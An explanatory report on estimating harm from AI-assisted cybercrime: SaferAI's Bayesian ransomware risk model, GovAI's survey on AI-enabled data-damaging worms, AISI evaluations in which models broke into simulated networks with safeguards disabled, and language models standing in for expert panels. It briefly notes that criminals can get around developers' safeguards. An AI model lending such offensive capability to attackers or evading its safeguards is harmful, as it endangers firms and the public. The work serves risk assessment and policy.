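The experts disagreed about whether better AI would bring in more attackers. Some argued that technical skill isn't the main barrier. LockBit, for example, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin, and a group needs a reputation before victims take its threats seriously. Others expected newcomers to manage without an operator by using old, freely available ransomware code.

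Several experts noted that AI could allow more attempts by automating the slowest work, such as finding flaws and writing the code to exploit them. The counterargument was that a group might not want to attack more often, because each attack increases the chance of attracting police attention.

The experts also disagreed about how much AI would help attackers spread through a network. AI might help weaker groups catch up without helping strong ones do anything new. Its effect on the average would then depend on what share of attacks the weaker groups make, and a few skilled groups probably make most attacks. The experts were especially unsure whether an AI that is good at hacking puzzles would also be good at negotiating a ransom.

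Knowing these reasons makes the estimates easier to revise. For example, an analyst with evidence that police attention limits attacks can lower the estimated number of attempts without changing the other factors.

### From answers to distributions

A simulation needs a full probability distribution for each factor, so the team fitted one to each expert's answers. For probabilities, the team used the beta distribution, which runs from 0 to 1 and can be skewed either way. A program adjusts the curve until it peaks at the expert's best guess and the expert's range contains about as much of the probability as the expert specified.

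Quantities such as the number of groups have no natural upper limit. For these the team used the PERT distribution, a beta distribution stretched to run from a minimum a to a maximum b, with its peak at m. Its mean is

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

The program chooses a and b to fit the expert's range. For example, a PERT distribution from 1 to 70 with its peak at 10 roughly fits the baseline number of groups. Its 95th percentile is about 40, as in the baseline, but its 5th percentile is about 4 instead of 1. Its mean is (1 + 4 × 10 + 70) / 6 = 18.5, nearly twice the most likely value.

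Using 18.5 groups instead of 10 raises the yearly harm from $102 million to $189 million. Multiplying the most likely values, as in the simple calculation, can therefore greatly underestimate the expected harm.

### The network of attack steps

The team connected the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities in which arrows show what each quantity depends on. Arrows lead from the two benchmark scores to the factors, and from the factors to the total harm. Entering a new score updates every factor that depends on it.

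For the attack steps, the network uses the rule

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step n | step n − 1)

The vertical bar means "given that". Reaching any step requires success at all the earlier ones, so each probability needs only the previous step as its condition.

The steps don't have to be independent for the rule to work. A firm that leaves a flaw open for months may also have weak passwords, so an attacker who has got in may have a better than average chance of gaining administrator rights. The rule accounts for this if experts estimate the chance of the second step only for firms where the first step worked. If they estimate it for an average firm instead, the result will tend to be too low.

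The method can also handle alternative routes. If an attacker can try two independent routes, with success chances of 50% and 40%, the chance that at least one works is 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 70%. If trying one route rules out the other, the chances can't be combined this way.

### Sampling one expert at a time

Each run of the Monte Carlo simulation picks one of the nine experts at random and draws every factor from that expert's distributions. Drawing each factor from a different expert would give a different answer.

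For example, suppose one expert expects 10 groups to make 200 attempts each, or 2,000 in total, and another expects 30 groups to make 600 each, or 18,000. Sampling one expert at a time preserves this disagreement by keeping each expert's answers together. Half of the results are 2,000 and half are 18,000, with a mean of 10,000. If the simulation mixed the experts' answers, half of its results would be 6,000, a total that neither expert expects, and the mean would drop to 8,000.

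Every expert has equal weight, so one extreme answer can dominate the mean, as it can in a small survey of losses. The real panel's results were skewed in this way, with more than three-quarters of the simulated values for the AI cases falling below the mean.

### What the model found

Murray and colleagues report that the AI of 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. In the "saturated" case, where an AI could solve essentially all the benchmark tasks, expected harm was higher still in all nine.

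This is weaker evidence than it appears, because only the ransomware scenario has estimates from human experts. The team also selected scenarios in which it already expected AI to help attackers, so increases in seven out of nine are little evidence about attacks in general. The two decreases, in espionage and ransomware against large firms, may not be real, because the language models often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the mean even if the most likely value stays the same.

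No single factor drove the increase across the scenarios. Because the model multiplies its factors, small changes in each can produce a large change in total harm. If AI raised the number of groups, attempts, success rate and damage by 25% each, harm would rise by 144%. If the experts' estimates were 25% too high on all four factors, the model would also overstate harm by 144%.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. This may reflect real uncertainty about what advanced AI will do, but part of the difference is mathematical, because probabilities can't exceed 100%. A step that already succeeds 60% of the time can improve by at most two-thirds, while the number of groups could rise tenfold.

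Some answers suggest that the task was too demanding. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for all five tasks linked to a factor, as if the AI's ability made no difference.

### Why agreement with the group is not calibration

The team also tested whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each estimate, it measured the width of the expert's range and the distance between the expert's best guess and the group mean. It then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two, which is 1 if an expert's wider ranges always go with larger distances and 0 if there is no such pattern. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

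The reasoning is that an expert whose estimate is far from those of equally well-informed colleagues has reason to doubt it and should give a wider range. By this standard, the expert at 0.8 responded sensibly to disagreement, while the expert at 0.08 gave ranges almost unrelated to it.

Calibration, however, depends on the true value, and the whole group may be wrong. If eight experts expect 20 groups and there turn out to be 100, a ninth who gave a narrow range around 95 would score badly for that estimate despite being right. Murray and colleagues also note that all the experts might be far from the true value.

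The correlation also uses only the order of the ranges from narrowest to widest, so an expert who made every range ten times narrower would get the same score while becoming far more overconfident. It doesn't account for the confidence that experts attached to each range either, though a 60% range should be narrower than a 95% one.

Nobody could have measured calibration directly, because the questions concern hypothetical AI systems. Even for existing systems, nobody knows how many groups use them or how often each step succeeds.

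### Independence, two benchmarks and a static attacker

The steps can depend on one another, but the model treats the four main factors as independent once the AI's ability is fixed. A higher success rate should attract more attackers. If AI doubled the success rate and that attracted 50% more groups, harm would triple, but an expert who considered the two factors separately might miss the second effect. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this and say they kept the network simple to make the calculations manageable. They also note that conditioning on the benchmark score captures some of the shared influence.

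Sampling one expert at a time doesn't fully solve the problem. An expert may be unsure whether AI will help criminals at all. If it does, most factors should be high together. But the simulation draws each factor separately from that expert's distributions, so high values for some factors are often combined with low values for others. These partly cancel out, which probably makes the range for total harm too narrow.

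Using two technical benchmarks to represent all of an AI's abilities is harder to defend. Neither tests persuasion or social engineering, which matter for extortion. The team replies that results on technical tasks still give some indication of wider ability. One argument in the panel's discussion was that these results used to be a more reliable guide, when an AI that was better at coding was usually better at everything. Developers now train models intensively on technical subjects, so a model can get much better at hacking without getting better at negotiating.

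Adding benchmarks would greatly increase the experts' work. With two benchmarks of five difficulty levels each, an expert would have to consider 25 combinations of levels for every factor instead of five levels. The team suggests that future models could combine several benchmark scores into one measure of ability.

The attackers in the model also never change their plan. They always try to both encrypt files and steal data, and an attempt that fails at either counts as causing no harm. Real groups can extort a victim with stolen data alone, and the ransomware group Cl0p has increasingly done so. If other groups did the same, the number of attacks that fit this scenario would fall even if total extortion rose. Murray and colleagues accept that analysts will have to revise and replace such models as crime changes.

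Defenders don't react in the model either, although they can use AI to find and fix flaws. The team left this out because it expects attackers to adopt AI faster. That may hold for a year or so, but the saturated case is less reliable because defenders would have had more time to adapt by then. The model also assumes that every group has unrestricted access to the AI. The team replies that criminals can still get around developers' safeguards, and that a future version could multiply the result by the chance that a group has access.

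The spread of the simulated results reflects uncertainty about the average yearly harm. With language models as the estimators, the 5th and 95th percentiles for this scenario with 2025 AI were about $9 million and $1.7 billion. This means a 5% chance that the long-run average exceeds $1.7 billion, not that one year in twenty will be that bad. The team recommends modelling extreme losses separately, because experts find it hard to account for them when they estimate an average.

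### When AI outgrows the benchmarks

The scores behind the 2025 case are now out of date. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench tasks in May 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 tasks Anthropic ran later that year. The highest BountyBench score in the risk model was o3's 12.5%, which the team warned probably understated what newer systems could do. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models.

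The "state of the art" results therefore describe 2025. For an analyst working in late 2026, the saturated case is probably a better guide, at least for factors linked to Cybench, where scores were rising quickly. The two benchmarks may not saturate at the same time, but the analyst can enter a separate level for each in the network.

The risk model estimates the same harm for an AI that can just solve the hardest task on both benchmarks as for one that is much more capable. Extending it would require harder benchmarks and a new round of expert estimates, and by the time a panel had finished, the best AI might be able to solve those harder tasks too.

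Murray and colleagues expect the number of double-extortion attacks per group to rise substantially once AI saturates BountyBench. Companies that track cybercrime should notice a rise that large, so the prediction can be tested. If the rise didn't happen, that would be evidence against the panel's estimates or the assumption that defences stay the same. A rise would be harder to interpret, because AI, defences and criminal markets all change at the same time.

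### Using such a network to set limits

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have proposed using Bayesian networks for a different purpose, to identify the point at which an AI model's risk becomes intolerable (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*). They reviewed the limits AI developers set for themselves and found that many rely only on capability tests or narrow threat scenarios. The wording is often vague. Amazon's limit refers to "material uplift" for a moderately skilled attacker, and Microsoft's to "meaningful uplift" for a low- to medium-skilled one.

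Jackson and colleagues argue that limits should be quantitative, so that developers can tell when they are getting close. Their proposed network would combine benchmark scores with other evidence, such as the results of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Analysts would update it as new evidence arrived. The researchers illustrate the approach with phishing but don't propose a single definitive threshold.

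SaferAI's model uses only benchmark scores to represent AI's ability, but it produces a figure in dollars per year, which a regulator could compare directly with a limit. For now, Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. They consider the model better suited to comparisons, such as deciding which attacks or steps defenders should work on first.

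## Estimating damage from AI-assisted computer worms

SaferAI could check its ransomware model against yearly ransom payments, but some attacks are too rare for that. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), John Halstead and Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit, estimate how much AI could add to the damage from data-damaging worms. A worm is malicious software that spreads between computers by itself, and a data-damaging worm encrypts, wipes or corrupts files on many of them. Halstead and Righetti found only two large attacks of this kind since 2009.

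The report argues that the hardest part of a worm attack is writing an "elite exploit", which is attack code that works against more than ten million computers, gives the attacker a high degree of control and doesn't depend on a victim's mistake. Few groups can write one today. The report estimates how much yearly damage would rise if AI let many more people do it.

### A base rate from two events

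The WannaCry and NotPetya worms both appeared in 2017. WannaCry was apparently an attempt to raise money for North Korea, and NotPetya was a Russian attack on Ukraine that spread to companies in other countries. Halstead and Righetti put the chance of such an attack at about 13% a year, based on two events in roughly 16 years. They estimate the losses at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya, so the yearly average is on the order of $1 billion.

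Two events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If such worms arrive independently and at a steady pace, two in 16 years is consistent with any frequency from about 0.02 to 0.39 a year (a 90% interval). These two also weren't independent, because both used attack tools that the US National Security Agency had developed and that outsiders leaked in April 2017. Counting the leak as the event would give one event instead of two. The average loss depends almost entirely on NotPetya. Without it, the average would be about $60 million a year.

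A dataset by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer could extend the record with older worms. It lists 17 major worms from 1998 to 2023, most from before 2005. Only four of the 17 damaged data, and email filters and automatic updates have since made worms much harder to launch, so Halstead and Righetti use the older cases mainly as evidence that many people will release a worm if they can.

### What WannaCry and NotPetya cost

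Johansmeyer's dataset also lists a loss for each worm, including $65 billion for SoBig in 2003 and $67 billion for MyDoom in 2004. Halstead and Righetti reject these totals. None of the original sources explains its method, and many of the early figures come from consultancies that may have gained from alarming numbers. At one congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for SoBig ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. One estimate of the Melissa worm's damage is more than $1 billion, while the figure in the culprit's plea agreement is more than $80 million.

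Johansmeyer shares these doubts. Where sources differed, he took the higher figure, partly because he wanted to show that even generous estimates of cyber losses are lower than many people claim. That choice suits his argument, but it makes the dataset a poor source for an average.

Halstead and Righetti found only one academic study of NotPetya's damage with a stated method. In that study, Crosignani and colleagues (2023) added up the losses that eight companies outside Ukraine reported, which came to $1.8 billion. They then compared the revenue of those companies' customers with that of similar firms the attack had not affected, and found a shortfall of $7.3 billion. The total is $9.1 billion, or about $12.4 billion in 2026 prices, and four-fifths of it is inferred from the comparison rather than reported by companies.

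The total could be too high because some of the lost sales probably went to rivals or happened later. But it leaves out governments and all Ukrainian companies, and Ukraine had about 75% of the infections, so it could also be too low. Adjusting for Ukraine raises the total to roughly $17 billion.

A second method gives a much lower estimate of $2.6 billion worldwide. It starts from a claim by Ukraine's finance minister that the attack cost the country 0.5% of its GDP, or about $1,100 per infected computer, which Halstead and Righetti scaled up for richer countries. They give this estimate less weight because nobody can verify the minister's claim, and the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such figures "rather arbitrary calculations". The figure of "about $10 billion" is therefore a judgement between estimates that differ more than sixfold.

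The evidence on WannaCry is weaker still. Halstead and Righetti get an upper limit of $4 billion by applying NotPetya's cost of about $17,000 per infected computer to WannaCry's 230,000 infections. WannaCry did less damage to each computer, so the true figure should be lower. They get a lower limit of about $1 billion from a study that found £6 million of losses in English hospitals, which they scale up first to the whole National Health Service and then to the world. One of their footnotes uses a cruder scaling, which assumes that the world economy lost the same share as the health service did of its budget. This gives $4.4 billion to $68 billion, depending on which estimate of the health service's losses they use.

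### The worst case

Both attacks could have been far worse. WannaCry contained a kill switch, which a security researcher triggered after about seven hours, and NotPetya's makers designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti estimate what unrestricted versions would have cost in 2017.

| Method | Estimated damage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry spreads for 2 to 13 more hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion | Ignores defenders' response |
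| The world loses the same share of GDP as Ukraine | $408 billion | Relies on the minister's claim |
| The world loses the same share of computers as Ukraine | $25 billion | Covers only replacement computers |
| Scenarios from Lloyd's, the London insurance market | $85 billion to $193 billion | Lloyd's doesn't fully explain its calculations |

The first method assumes that infections keep doubling every 1.2 hours:

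Infections after t more hours = 230,000 × 2^(t/1.2)

Four more hours would result in roughly 2.3 million infections and $21 billion in damage. Thirteen would result in more than 400 million infections, which is every computer that could have been vulnerable. But real outbreaks slow down as the worm runs out of new targets and defenders disconnect their systems. Damage also grows more slowly than infections, since a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have had to close.

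The third method contains an error. Losing 5% of two billion computers, at $500 each, would cost $50 billion, twice the figure in the report. This doesn't change the conclusion, because Halstead and Righetti already consider the method's estimate too low.

The damage estimates rely most on Lloyd's 2019 scenarios, in which ransomware worms infect 30 million computers or more. The damage in these scenarios is about $2,600 to $2,800 per infected computer, far below the $17,000 for NotPetya. This suggests that applying the cost per computer from a small outbreak to a large one would overestimate the damage. But the worms in these scenarios arrive by email and need someone to open a file, so a worm that spread without human action might reach more computers.

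Halstead and Righetti conclude that the worst-case damage from a worm in 2017 was on the order of $100 billion. A worm would need to be more sophisticated to do as much harm today, so they use about $150 billion as an upper limit for a present-day attack and $10 billion as a lower limit. But when they run their model on the survey answers, they use a lower limit of $1 billion. If the limits mark a 90% interval of a lognormal distribution, the mean is about $54 billion with the $10 billion lower limit and $39 billion with the $1 billion one. Reducing the lower limit tenfold reduces the mean by less than a third because the mean depends mostly on rare, very costly worms.

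### Capability, willingness and damages

The model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most powerful states. For each class, capability is the chance that an attacker could build a data-damaging worm within a year. Willingness is the chance that at least one member of the class would release it if able. Multiplying them gives p, the yearly chance of an attack from that class:

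p = capability × willingness

P(at least one attack) = 1 − ∏(1 − p)

Expected damage = P(at least one attack) × damage per attack

The symbol ∏ means multiplying the five values of (1 − p), which gives the chance that no class attacks. Adding the five values of p instead would double-count years in which two classes attack. The model covers only the first major attack of the year, because that attack might prompt better defences or inspire imitators.

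Halstead and Righetti split capability into writing the attack code and doing everything else. These are their median estimates assuming no further progress in AI, and p is calculated from them.

| Attacker | Can write the code | Can do the rest | Willing | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Professional hacker | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
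| State team of 100 | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| State team of 1,000 | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

The chance of at least one attack is then 4.2% a year. With a mean damage of $39 billion, the expected damage is about $1.6 billion a year, close to the historical average.

If AI raised a professional hacker's chance of writing the code from 0.1% to 25%, p for professional hackers would become 1.7%, the overall chance would rise to 5.8%, and expected damage would grow by about $0.6 billion a year. If AI also raised the chance of doing the rest from 8% to 50%, expected damage would grow by about $4 billion. Halstead and Righetti think that an AI good at writing the code would probably be good at the other tasks too, so the smaller figure is likely too low.

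The model also assumes that everyone in a class has the same ability, a simplification that could matter even more. It makes 8% the chance that all professional hackers can do the rest of the work, not the share of them who can. The survey suggests there are at least 10,000 such hackers. If 25% could write the code and 8% of those could do the rest, 200 people could build the worm. If only one in a hundred of them were willing, the expected number of attackers would be two, and the chance of at least one attack would be 1 − e^(−2), or 86%, instead of 1.7%. The truth probably lies between these readings. Halstead and Righetti write that, in retrospect, it might have been better to include the number of attackers as a separate factor.

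The formula also treats the five classes as independent, although another leak could equip several of them at once. Two independent classes that each had a 10% yearly chance of attacking would produce a 19% chance of at least one attack per year. That chance would be only 10% if the two classes always attacked in the same years.

### What the survey found

To get other opinions, GovAI ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people and paid them an average of about $700. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 cybersecurity experts answered. In December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters and 4 experts did. Respondents read a 16-page summary that left out GovAI's own estimates, and they didn't discuss their answers with one another.

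They had to imagine that a study at the end of 2025 had found that frontier AI let 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers write an elite exploit after three months of full-time work. By default, they also had to assume that the AI was open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run it, and that it had no safeguards.

Given the respondents' estimates of capability and willingness, expected damage from the first major worm rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in the model. Respondents also estimated the risk directly. The baseline chances in this table are calculated from the increases in the report.

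| Median estimate for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion, baseline | about 12% | about 5% |
| The same, if AI has the capability | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all worms, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, if AI has the capability | $67 billion | $33 billion |

In the direct answers, the risk is roughly three to five times the baseline. The increases in expected damage, $52 billion and $23 billion, are much larger than the model's, partly because they cover every worm in the year. But the baselines are also about ten times the historical average, and Halstead and Righetti call them implausible.

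Very small probabilities may explain much of this. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance that baseline damage would fall between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If damage in that range averaged $3 trillion, that answer alone would add $3 billion to expected annual damage. Few people can tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance, but here the difference changes expected damage by $2.7 billion a year. The ratios are probably more reliable than the dollar amounts, because someone who overestimates the chance of extreme losses is likely to do so both with and without AI.

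Respondents disagreed most about the middle and upper classes of attacker. Halstead and Righetti put the chance that a ten-person team would be willing to release such a worm at 4%, the median expert said 60%, and the median superforecaster said 90%. The 4% figure is low because worms attract attention that criminals don't want. The gang behind Conficker, which infected about ten million computers in 2008, never used it for a major attack because it had drawn too much attention. For the most powerful states, the three estimates were 3%, 35% and 5%, in the same order. Experts also disagreed about whether states like North Korea would be able to write the code. Some put the chance at 1% to 5%, while several others put it above 50%.

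Putting each group's medians into the formula gives a baseline chance of attack of 4% for GovAI, 38% for the experts and 26% for the superforecasters. The risk in the experts' estimate comes mostly from the most powerful states, while in the superforecasters' it comes mostly from ten-person teams and smaller states. A government that wanted to deter attackers would need to know which group was right about where the risk comes from.

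Such estimates are meant to help developers and regulators judge when a risk is too large, but the answer depends on whether they compare the limit with the damage from a single worm or with the expected increase in annual damage. California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses a threshold of $1 billion in economic harm, while OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion. A single worm that caused $150 billion in damage would exceed both thresholds, while an expected increase of $5 billion a year would exceed only California's.

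### Asking for the parts or for the total

The survey allows a rough comparison between estimating the risk directly and estimating its parts. If damage is lognormal with a 90% interval from $1 billion to $150 billion, about 55% of worms cause at least $10 billion. The experts' answers about the parts then imply a 21% yearly chance of a worm that large, compared with their direct estimate of 12%. For the superforecasters, the figures are 14% and 5%. The two sets of answers come from different waves of the survey, which limits the comparison. One such attack occurred in about 16 years, or 6% a year, which is closer to the direct estimates. This is weak evidence, because it depends on a single attack that the respondents already knew about.

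A critic of SaferAI's ransomware model has argued for asking experts to estimate total yearly damage directly. Experts can then consider that profitable attacks attract more attackers, that heavy losses make defenders spend more, and that the easiest victims have already been hit, all of which SaferAI's formula leaves out. The critic also distrusts the agreement that narrow questions produce. If experts agree on every part of the estimate but not on the total, they must disagree with the organisers' formula, and publishing only the formula's result hides that disagreement. The critic still wants experts to give their reasons, with explicit calculations where they help.

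SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about. Two experts who estimate total damage may have different attacks in mind, so their disagreement is hard to interpret. The researchers cite studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking a quantity into parts improved estimates, though they concede that the studies are old and may not apply to AI. A single total also doesn't show which step of an attack defenders should block. The researchers accept that any accuracy gained from narrow questions might be lost when the answers are combined, and they hope to check future models against direct estimates.

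Halstead and Righetti used both methods because each can expose errors in the other. They also kept their model small, citing research in which simple forecasting models usually did as well as complex ones, especially when data was sparse. Their results give some support to both methods. The disagreement over criminals' willingness appeared only in answers to the questions about parts, and they needed the direct questions to detect that the formula leaves something out.

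Worms are too rare for researchers to settle the dispute by studying them, but they could study other kinds of cybercrime. They could choose 40 quantities that will become public within a year, such as ransom payments or insurance claims in particular countries and industries. They would randomly assign half of the experts to estimate the totals directly and the other half to estimate the parts. They would then combine the parts using a formula fixed in advance and score both sets of forecasts against the results. Some of the quantities should come from markets where profits or defences are changing quickly. If the formula was less accurate than the direct estimates mainly in those markets, the critic's explanation would probably be right.

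### The timing forecasts and what came after

In the first wave, respondents also estimated when AI would reach the capability they had imagined. The GovAI report's summary gives median forecasts of 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters, while a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which produced working attack code 181 times on a test where an earlier Claude model had done so twice in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti now consider both forecasts conservative.

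They don't claim that AI already has this capability. At the time of writing, nobody had released a model like Mythos without strong safeguards, and the report describes no real study of what moderately skilled hackers can do with one. But they find it hard to rule out that an unrestricted model at that level would be enough.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also underestimated AI progress. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*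 lists 12 such runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Eight months earlier, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier AISI network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the security tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had already cut this to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If both trends start in mid-2025, the task length reached by mid-2031 at the slower pace would be reached by early 2029 at the faster one.

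The December test doesn't show that AI can now produce a worm like NotPetya, because breaking into one network is a different task from writing code that works against ten million computers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further limits. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, no human or AI defenders responded to the attack, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which was the subject of GovAI's survey. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets.

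GovAI's damage estimates assume that the capability exists, so its early arrival wouldn't make them wrong, but it would give them more weight in an estimate of this year's risk. For example, if the capability would add $5 billion a year in expected damage, an analyst who gave it a 10% chance of existing this year would add $0.5 billion to the baseline, and one who gave it an 80% chance would add $4 billion.

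A bad forecast about AI progress casts doubt on any answer that depends on AI's abilities, such as how much it would help with the rest of the work on a worm. An error in those answers would probably make the damage estimates too low. The bad forecast is not evidence that the same people misjudged criminals' willingness or the cost of repairing computers. It also counts as roughly one error rather than 21, because the respondents all answered before the same surprise. A median date of 2031 still leaves some chance of arrival in 2026, so the medians alone are not enough to judge how badly calibrated the forecasts were.

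Defenders have had more help than the survey assumed by default. Anthropic at first limited Mythos Preview to about 150 vetted organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The median expert and the median superforecaster both expected that giving defenders a four-month head start would reduce the risk compared with immediate open release, though some respondents doubted four months would be enough. AISI has found that recent open-weight models match the security skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model at its level would have appeared between August and November 2026.

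Nobody will be able to score the survey's probabilities for 2026. The higher ones were conditional on a study at the end of 2025 that never took place, and the baseline ones were conditional on AI no longer improving.

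## Language models in place of an expert panel

SaferAI needed thousands of estimates for its nine scenarios, but its nine experts covered only one scenario. Expert panels are slow and expensive. For NUREG-1150, a study of severe accident risks at five US nuclear plants, several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years. Even an ordinary three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), and each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour.

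For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used a language model to simulate the experts' estimates. Lorenz and Fritz, of the CISPA security research centre in Germany, tested how reliable such estimates are. Fritz is also a co-author of SaferAI's report, so the two projects aren't fully independent.

### How a model plays a panel

Lorenz and Fritz give a language model five personas, including a malware analyst from an antivirus laboratory, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona receives the scenario, the baseline facts and the question, and returns an estimate with reasons. Another copy of the model, acting as mediator, summarises the spread of answers and the main arguments without attributing them. The personas then revise their estimates, and the panel's answer is the average.

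SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5, also with five personas. It instructed the model to break a benchmark task into steps, judge how hard they were, make a first estimate, consider what the estimate's range would imply, and settle on final figures. The team left out the second round because early trials showed no significant change in the quality of the estimates. One human expert checked all the results for implausible values.

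### SaferAI's comparison on ransomware

In the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues found that the language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, were often lower than the experts', by up to 70%. Total risk could differ more than tenfold because the risk model multiplies its factors. For example, two quantities that are each 70% lower make the total 11 times lower.

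The close match on probabilities is less impressive because people and the model started from the same baseline, and the probabilities had limited room to rise. An estimator that repeated the baseline might also have come fairly close.

Some of the model's estimates fell as the AI's assumed ability rose. That contradicts the instructions, which stated that an AI able to solve a hard task could also solve all the easier ones. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model may have reacted to a task's apparent relevance to the attack step. Its assessment of difficulty may also have been more accurate than their ranking. The human experts saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to give steadily rising estimates.

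The personas also disagreed less with one another than the human experts did. The humans' estimates of total harm developed a heavier tail as the AI became more capable, but the model's estimates showed no clear pattern. Murray and colleagues conclude that the totals based on the model may be systematically too low.

### Predicting scores that are already known

Nobody knows the true answers to SaferAI's questions, so Lorenz and Fritz tested language models on a related task with known answers. They took published results for AI agents on three security benchmarks, hid one score at a time, and asked a panel of five personas to estimate it from the remaining scores and a short description of each agent. This table gives the correlation between estimates and true scores in the February 2026 version of the paper.

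| Benchmark | Scores to predict | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 10 agents on three types of task | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Cybench | 16 agents | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| CyberGym | 12 agents | above 0.94 | above 0.94 |

A correlation of 1 means the estimates rise in a straight line with the true scores. A panel that halved every score would also get 1, so the size of the errors matters too. In a later version of the paper, the errors on Cybench were 4.5 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 4.9 for Opus 4.1. The ranges were much less reliable and contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time. An analyst who entered them into a simulation as 90% intervals would get too narrow a range of results.

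Lorenz and Fritz compared the panels with simple rules. On BountyBench, the rule was to guess the average score for the type of task, which had a correlation of 0.79. The panels improved on this rule. On the other two benchmarks, the rule was to guess the average of the remaining agents. That rule always has a correlation of exactly −1, because hiding a high score lowers the average of the rest, so beating it doesn't show that the panels predict well.

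The panels also did better with more information. On Cybench, the correlation was near zero or negative when the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, and above 0.85 when they revealed both. The improvement could mean that the models used the evidence well or that they had memorised the results.

### Recall that looks like skill

Cybench came out in August 2024, before either model's training data ended, so the models might have seen some of its early results. A model relying on memory would probably have done badly without agents' names, since it would need the name to look up an agent's score in a memorised table of results. Lorenz and Fritz first argued the opposite, that such a model would have done well even without names.

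The later version has better tests. When the researchers asked the models for each agent's score without giving them any other information, the errors were 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1, about three to four times as large as before. For agents whose results appeared after a model's training data ended, the errors were 5.3 and 6.7 points, only slightly higher than for the full set. Memory alone therefore can't explain the results.

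However, the agent descriptions may have revealed part of the answer. The researchers generated them automatically, and the one for Claude 4 Opus mentions its "higher success rate". The description of the agent that scored best at exploiting flaws on BountyBench emphasises "exploit development". Neither memory test rules this out.

Filling a gap in a table is much easier than estimating how many criminals will start using ransomware. Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge that benchmarks leave out defenders' responses and other conditions of real attacks.

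### Matching people who may be wrong

Lorenz and Fritz next repeated a study from March 2025, in which two human panels estimated the chance that an attacker with AI help would succeed in developing malware. The baseline without AI was 25%. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by 5.0 percentage points on average and Opus 4.1's by 12.8, while the two human panels' estimates differed from each other by 16.6.

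GPT-5.1 was closer to one human panel than a second panel was, which the paper presents as encouraging. This agreement is not evidence of accuracy, because nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth. The two panels were 16.6 points apart, so at least one must be wrong by 8.3 points or more on average, and GPT-5.1 must have been at least 11.6 points from the second panel.

The experts noticed that the solving time used to rate one puzzle overstated its technical difficulty, which the models may have missed. The experts estimated a 30% to 39% chance of success, while the models estimated 51% to 61%.

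### Two models on the same ransomware questions

For the later version, the researchers also asked both models SaferAI's ransomware questions. The table shows the median final estimates for an AI that can solve the hardest benchmark task. The last row is the product of the two medians.

| | Baseline | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
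| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

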